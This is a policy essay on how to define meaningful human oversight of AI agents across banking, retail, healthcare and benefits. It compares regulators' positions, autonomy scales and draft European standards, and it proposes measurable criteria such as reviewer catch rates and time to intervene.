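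Even in a bank, the director's responsibility can't fully replace a reviewer's work. If an agent refuses 200 loans, UK data protection law won't treat the refusals as human decisions just because a director is accountable for them, since she didn't consider any of the applications. The bank would have to offer the applicants the safeguards for automated decisions. Fining the director also wouldn't restore the house a customer lost because her deposit was locked away. Before a transfer that the bank couldn't recover, the director's reasonable steps might include having somebody telephone the customer.

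## What would a definition that works across sectors contain?

Somebody has to check what an AI system does, whoever is accountable for it, and very different people will check a tool sold to both banks and hospitals. Regulators could define the reviewer's job once for every industry. They could also agree on a common core and let each sector set the details, such as how much time a reviewer needs, or leave the human's role undefined and require only good results. A common core looks the most promising, but it will achieve little unless sectors set the details and companies test whether their reviewers can do the job.

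### The case for a single definition

The clearest support for a single definition comes from the consortium member who warned in February 2026 against sector-specific definitions, arguing that providers need clarity. Even that member did not ask for identical rules in every sector, which hardly anyone seems to want.

A good argument for a single definition is that it needn't impose a single duty. In every industry, "human in the loop" could mean that a person approves an action before it takes effect, while each regulator decides which actions need approval. A shop could then say that it has no human in the loop for small refunds without admitting wrongdoing. Researchers surveying different industries would also be counting the same thing.

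This answers much of the worry that one definition can't suit both a recruiter and a hospital. It works less well for "meaningful", because whether a reviewer had enough time depends on what she was reviewing. Two minutes may be plenty for a cracked kettle but far too little for a cancer diagnosis.

### The case for a common core

The trade body techUK comes closest to proposing a common core. Its *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, which covers essential services such as energy, water and transport, calls for regulators to publish shared expectations for AI assurance, meaning the evidence that a system can be trusted. It also calls for government and regulators to work through the sector regulators on criteria for when AI-supported decisions need extra safeguards. Human oversight is only part of these proposals, but the same division of labour would suit it. For example,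 the energy regulator, which knows what goes wrong in power stations, would decide when they need a human reviewer.

A blank that each regulator has to fill is better than a vague word, because everyone can see whether the regulator has filled it. But most of the definition's meaning is in those details. If every regulator agrees that a reviewer needs "enough time" and none gives an amount, they have agreed on very little. If each sets a different amount, a provider could face as many thresholds as it now faces definitions.

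### The case for requiring only results

Suppose one lender has no reviewers and wrongly refuses 5 applicants in every 1,000, while another employs reviewers and wrongly refuses 12. Applicants are better off with the first lender, but a rule requiring reviewers would favour the second. A rule about results would avoid this problem, and it would still work if changes in technology made a particular kind of review useless.

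The FCA leans this way. Legal 500 reports that in October 2026 Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, encouraged firms to use the Consumer Duty's outcomes-based framework. Travers Smith's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) welcomes the FCA's reliance on broad principles and says that too much regulation now could stifle innovation. Travers Smith is a law firm writing for private capital firms, which would have to follow any new rules. According to the Bank of England, consortium members noted in February that a principles-based approach could accommodate systems that act autonomously or learn as they go.

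The consortium's work is some evidence that people can manage without precise definitions. At its workshop on unusual, high-impact uses of AI, members debated early on where an ordinary use becomes an "edge case". According to the Bank of England's June minutes, they decided they didn't need an exact boundary and concentrated on uses whose novelty made traditional controls hard to apply. They still produced a method for handling failures.

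However, results are a poor guide to rare disasters. If none has happened in *n* independent cases, we can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To show that an agent wrongly empties a pension in fewer than one case in a million, a bank would need three million cases without such an error. At 2,000 cases a day, this would take more than four years, and the provider would surely have replaced the model by then.

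Good average results are also little help to an applicant who wants someone to listen to her explanation. The FCA wants human oversight and accountable managers as well as good results. A sensible compromise is to define what the overseer must be able to do and use results to check whether the overseer does it.

### Scales that measure an agent's autonomy

Several researchers have tried to create a common vocabulary by grading agents. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed the five roles, from operator to observer, that Mills later used for the FCA. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to work without its user's involvement.

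They distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Regulators could use this distinction to limit what an agent is able to do, how much it does unasked, or both.

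Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design choice. A developer can make a very capable agent consult the user before each action, or let a much weaker one work alone on a simple task. A company therefore can't excuse a lack of oversight by saying that its model is too advanced to oversee.

But the scale can't serve as a definition of human oversight as it stands, because Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI. If a second agent must approve every payment an agent makes, the first agent has an approver even though no person is involved. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and also lets many actions go unreviewed, as do Mills's "key steps". At its approver level, an agent asks for approval only in "specified risk scenarios".

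Other scales use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes one that Morris and colleagues published in 2023. They name each level after the AI's role, whereas Feng and colleagues name it after the user's:

| Term | Morris and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant | Level 2: the AI plays a substantive part, but only when a person calls on it | Level 3: the agent leads, and asks the person for advice |
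| Collaborator | Level 3: the person and the AI work as equals | Level 2: the person and the agent share the planning and the work |

A hospital that ordered a "consultant" agent could therefore get one that waits for questions or one that runs the job itself.

Another scale in the compendium partly measures how many things a system can do. Its lowest level is for systems that can carry out "a single automated task", and the next is for those that can carry out a range of tasks. Software that only pays refunds, with nobody watching, would be at the bottom of this scale and the top of Feng's.

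*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines another five levels, based on how people and AI share four kinds of authority. It covers only software development, but separating kinds of authority is a good idea because someone may have authority to approve a plan without having any part in writing it.

These scales are useful for describing how often an agent involves a person, but much less useful for judging whether the person does any good, because a reviewer with ten seconds and a reviewer with ten minutes both count as approvers. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue certificates describing how an agent behaves. A hospital might use such a certificate to confirm that an agent always stops before acting, but the certificate couldn't cover how many requests the hospital gives each nurse.

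### What the standards bodies have drafted

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are already working on wording for every sector as they write the technical standards that support the EU's AI Act. If the European Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows the standard can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced in October that they would speed up this work, and called the step exceptional and temporary.

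The third part of CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* covers human oversight. It contains terminology, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service, and is "not specific to any particular sector". It is still a draft. DIN published the German edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, and it was open for comment until 7 October.

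People looking for the draft may well end up with the wrong document. A guideline by Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), and *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, both refer readers to Part 1 for human oversight. Since May, however, CEN and CENELEC's draft of Part 1 has covered only logging.

The draft's definitions aren't free to read, because DIN charges at least €105.20 for the document. This is a small sum for a bank but an odd way to spread a common vocabulary. DIN does publish the table of contents, which lists three general categories of oversight:

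- retrospective review
- intervention after an alert
- continuous monitoring

The draft has no separate category for approving every output in advance. It does have a separate section for systems that identify people remotely, which includes a heading on technically preventing the release of "unreviewed identification outputs". This matches the AI Act's two-person check for some of those systems.

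Other headings closely match the problems with human review. They cover the time available to react, overload, testing for automation bias, and what to do if it is technically impossible for a person to intervene in real time. The draft also lists four things an overseer may need to do: disregard an output, override it, reverse it, or bring the system to a safe state. It is encouraging that the draft provides for systems that are too fast for anyone to stop.

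International work is less binding. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) reached the draft stage in November 2025, and DIN accepted comments until 16 February 2026. It would advise organisations rather than impose requirements. Spain's supervisor also offers its guideline only as practical recommendations until the European standards are ready.

### The consortium's final publication

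The Bank of England said in its response to the Treasury Committee that the AI Consortium would publish a report during 2026. In June, the co-chairs repeated that they would combine the four workshops' findings into a final publication later in the year.

That report has probably appeared. Börsen-Zeitung's *Bank of England* describes a report by a panel of the Bank's AI experts that includes employees of Amazon and Microsoft, which fits the consortium. According to the German newspaper, the panel warns that many organisations rely on fairly few AI suppliers, and doubts that suppliers will become easier to replace as quickly as AI spreads. It also discusses contagion between firms and calls for more transparency. The article doesn't mention a human in the loop, but a short news story about concentration is weak evidence of what the panel thought about oversight.

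The June meeting gives a better idea of the approach members were leaning toward. The explainability workshop had adopted a definition based on outcomes, which concerned understanding how decisions are made and whether systems behave as intended. Its case study included a human in the loop alongside adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and documents that an auditor can check. If the final text follows that approach, it will treat the human in the loop as one control among several and may not define the term.

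### A candidate core

Six elements recur in the laws, draft standards and experiments. The following wording is a synthesis of them, which no regulator or standards body has adopted:

*A person meaningfully oversees an AI system's action if she has a named role in overseeing it, can see relevant facts that the system did not select or write, is competent to judge them, has time to act before the harm becomes permanent, has the power to change or stop the result, and tests show that she uses this power when the system is wrong.*

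1. The named role makes clear whether a person approves single actions, supervises the system or answers for the result. California's rule that an insurer's refusal must identify the professional behind it is a strict version.
2. Independent information has more support from experiments than from law. The FDA lets doctors review the basis for a recommendation, but the software may be what explains that basis. Reviewers did better when they also saw the user's original instructions.
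3. Competence appears in the AI Act, the ICO's draft guidance and California's privacy rules. It includes knowing the system's typical mistakes as well as the subject.
4. Time appears in techUK's account of meaningful oversight and, indirectly, in the FDA's treatment of urgent decisions. The European draft has a heading for it.
5. The power to change or stop the result is the element that laws most often share. It should include freedom from punishment for using it.
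6. Evidence is what Ben Green asked governments for in 2022. Without it, a company could satisfy the other five elements on paper while its reviewers approved everything.

The timing element is deliberately loose. It requires that a human can intervene before harm becomes permanent, but not that they approve every action beforehand, so a human on the loop can qualify. For example, a clerk who checks refunds the next morning may still be able to pay a customer who was wrongly refused. An arrangement could therefore satisfy the core but not UK data protection law, under which the ICO wants the reviewer involved before the decision takes effect. The core would help companies describe their oversight, but it wouldn't replace the legal tests.

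### What each sector would have to fill in

To see how much the core leaves open, consider a shopping agent that pays by itself, software that alerts hospital staff to possible sepsis, and software that decides whether to reduce someone's benefits. These entries are suggestions:

| Element | Shopping agent | Hospital alert | Benefits decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named role | The customer for each order, and an employee for patterns across orders | The nurse responsible for the patient | A caseworker, and a supervisor for the whole system |
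| Independent information | The shop's own price, terms and delivery date | The patient, and his test results | Payslips and the claimant's own account |
| Competence | None that anyone can require of a customer | Clinical training, and knowledge of the software's weak points | Knowledge of benefit rules and common errors in the data |
| Time | A pause before payment, or a period for cancelling | Minutes, with staffing to match | Enough to finish before the next payment is due |
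| Power | Cancel the order, or withdraw the agent's permission | Treat the patient, or dismiss the alert | Keep or restore the payment |
| Evidence | How many bad test orders customers cancel | How quickly staff respond, and how many cases they miss | How many wrong reductions caseworkers stop |

#### The shopping agent

Suppose a mother asks an agent to buy school shoes for under £60. It finds a pair for £48, but in the wrong width and from a shop that doesn't accept returns. The company that runs the agent could hold each payment for an hour and send her the shop's own description of the shoes. If she reads it in time, she can cancel.

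The competence element fails here, because a company can train its employees but can't make customers pass a test. A customer may also be at work when the message arrives. The sector would therefore need spending limits that are tolerable for a customer who never reads a notice. If the agent were buying concert tickets that sell out in thirty seconds, even the pause would defeat the agent's purpose, and the customer's only real control would be the instructions she gave it beforehand.

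She also can't discover from one order that the agent favours shops that pay it commission, though an employee who compares thousands of orders might. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) explains that UK regulators worry agents could use personal data to steer people towards poorer choices. The regulators want businesses to consider how to disclose commercial interests, how customers give an agent permission to act, and how they can put mistakes right.

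Customers seem to understand some of the risk. Lewis Silkin cites a survey in which 66% trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. In another survey, 60% said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. Being able to stop gives customers some control, but it doesn't recover money the agent has already spent.

The FCA's plans might supply some of the missing details for payments. Legal 500 reports that the FCA will work with industry, other regulators and AI developers on a framework for agentic finance, covering an agent's identity, the authority a customer delegates to it, accountability and how the agent carries out actions. Covering identity and delegated authority would help settle who has which role and what a customer can withdraw. The framework would be more useful if it also set how long customers have to change their minds.

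#### The hospital alert

With a sepsis alert, nothing happens until a nurse responds, whereas in the usual arrangement the software takes an action that a person can block. If five patients develop sepsis in one day and the software raises an alert for four of them, a nurse who responds perfectly to every alert still learns nothing from the software about the fifth.

The core, as worded, would miss this failure because it concerns the system's actions, and here the harm comes from the system not raising an alert. The health sector would have to require somebody to check patients without alerts too, for instance through routine observations of every patient. Otherwise nurses might come to assume that a patient without an alert is well.

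False alarms also use up the time that the core requires. If the software raises 40 alerts a day and each takes five minutes to check, checking them takes more than three hours of nursing time. The hospital has to provide those hours or accept fewer alerts, which will probably mean more missed cases.

Suppose the hospital connects similar software to a pump and lets it stop a painkiller when a patient's breathing slows dangerously. If the pump has to act within ten seconds and a nurse needs two minutes to reach the bed, no one can meaningfully oversee that action, even if the nurse has an override button. People can decide in advance which patients should have the pump, test it, and correct its mistakes afterwards. But the hospital should say that it has no human in the loop when the pump acts. A useful definition has to allow that answer, because a company that must always report a human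 in the loop will find a way to report one even when no one can oversee the action.

#### The benefits decision

Suppose a claimant's employer pays her December wages early, so that she receives two months' pay in one month. The software takes that month's figure from the tax record, treats it as a doubling of her income and recommends cutting her benefit. A caseworker who checks the tax record will find the figure correct. The caseworker needs the payslips, or a conversation with the claimant, to see that the wages were paid early and the claimant's income has not doubled.

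If 3,000 employees were paid early before Christmas, caseworkers might approve 3,000 similar cuts, each of which looked reasonable. A supervisor would be more likely to notice the sudden rise in cuts. Caseworkers and supervisors therefore need different explanations of the software. At the consortium's February meeting, one member distinguished "local" explanations of a single output from "global" explanations of how a system behaves overall. Caseworkers mainly need local explanations and supervisors global ones, so one screen may not be enough for both.

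Using the power to stop also has different consequences here. Stopping a shopping agent is fairly safe because it usually means that no money leaves the customer's account, but stopping a benefits system could leave people unable to buy food. An AI-assisted cyberattack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions has already interrupted benefit payments, according to Börsen-Zeitung. The sector would have to define its safe state, which for benefits would often mean paying the old amount while someone investigates. Some claimants would then receive money they weren't entitled to, and accepting that is a political choice that no standards body can make for a government.

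### Measuring whether the oversight works

Companies could report the same few measures in every sector, even if regulators set different targets. The most informative are the share of planted errors that reviewers stop and the share of correct decisions that they reject. Reporting only the first would reward a reviewer who rejected everything.

The number of tests matters. If reviewers stop 40 of 50 planted errors, their measured catch rate is 80%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. A regulator that required at least 75% couldn't tell whether they had passed. If they stop 320 of 400, the measured rate is still 80%, but the range narrows to about 76% to 84%, so the regulator could conclude that they had passed.

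Time is easier to measure. For each action, a company can compare how long it takes for the harm to become permanent with how long it takes to alert somebody and for her to respond:

*spare time = time until permanent harm − time to raise the alert − time to respond*

If the result is negative, she was too late. Averages can mislead. Suppose the shopping agent holds a payment for 60 minutes and takes one minute to notify the customer. Half of customers respond within 20 minutes, so the typical customer has 39 minutes to spare, but one in five takes more than two hours, and the pause doesn't protect them. A regulator should therefore ask what share of people could respond in time, and perhaps also test the stop button by measuring how long employees take to use it in an unannounced rehearsal.

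Logs can also be used to check reviewers' information and workload. They can show how often reviewers open a document that the system didn't write, how many cases each reviewer handles, and whether reviewers catch fewer errors in the last hour of a shift than in the first. Opening a document doesn't prove that the reviewer read it, so these figures are best used to explain a poor catch rate, not as a substitute for measuring it.

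At the June meeting, one consortium member suggested separate playbooks for developers and deployers, and a workshop leader thought model scorecards could help firms apply them consistently. A scorecard for oversight could likewise have two parts. The developer would report what its screen shows and how quickly its stop control works, and the deployer would report its reviewers' training, workload and the share of errors they catch. The developer could give much of its part to every deployer, but each deployer would have to measure its own reviewers.

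A company could make its results look better by planting only obvious errors, so someone other than the provider and the reviewers' manager should choose the errors. A small clinic can't easily afford to run 400 tests, but several clinics that use the same software could combine their results if their staff have similar training and a similar number of alerts to answer.
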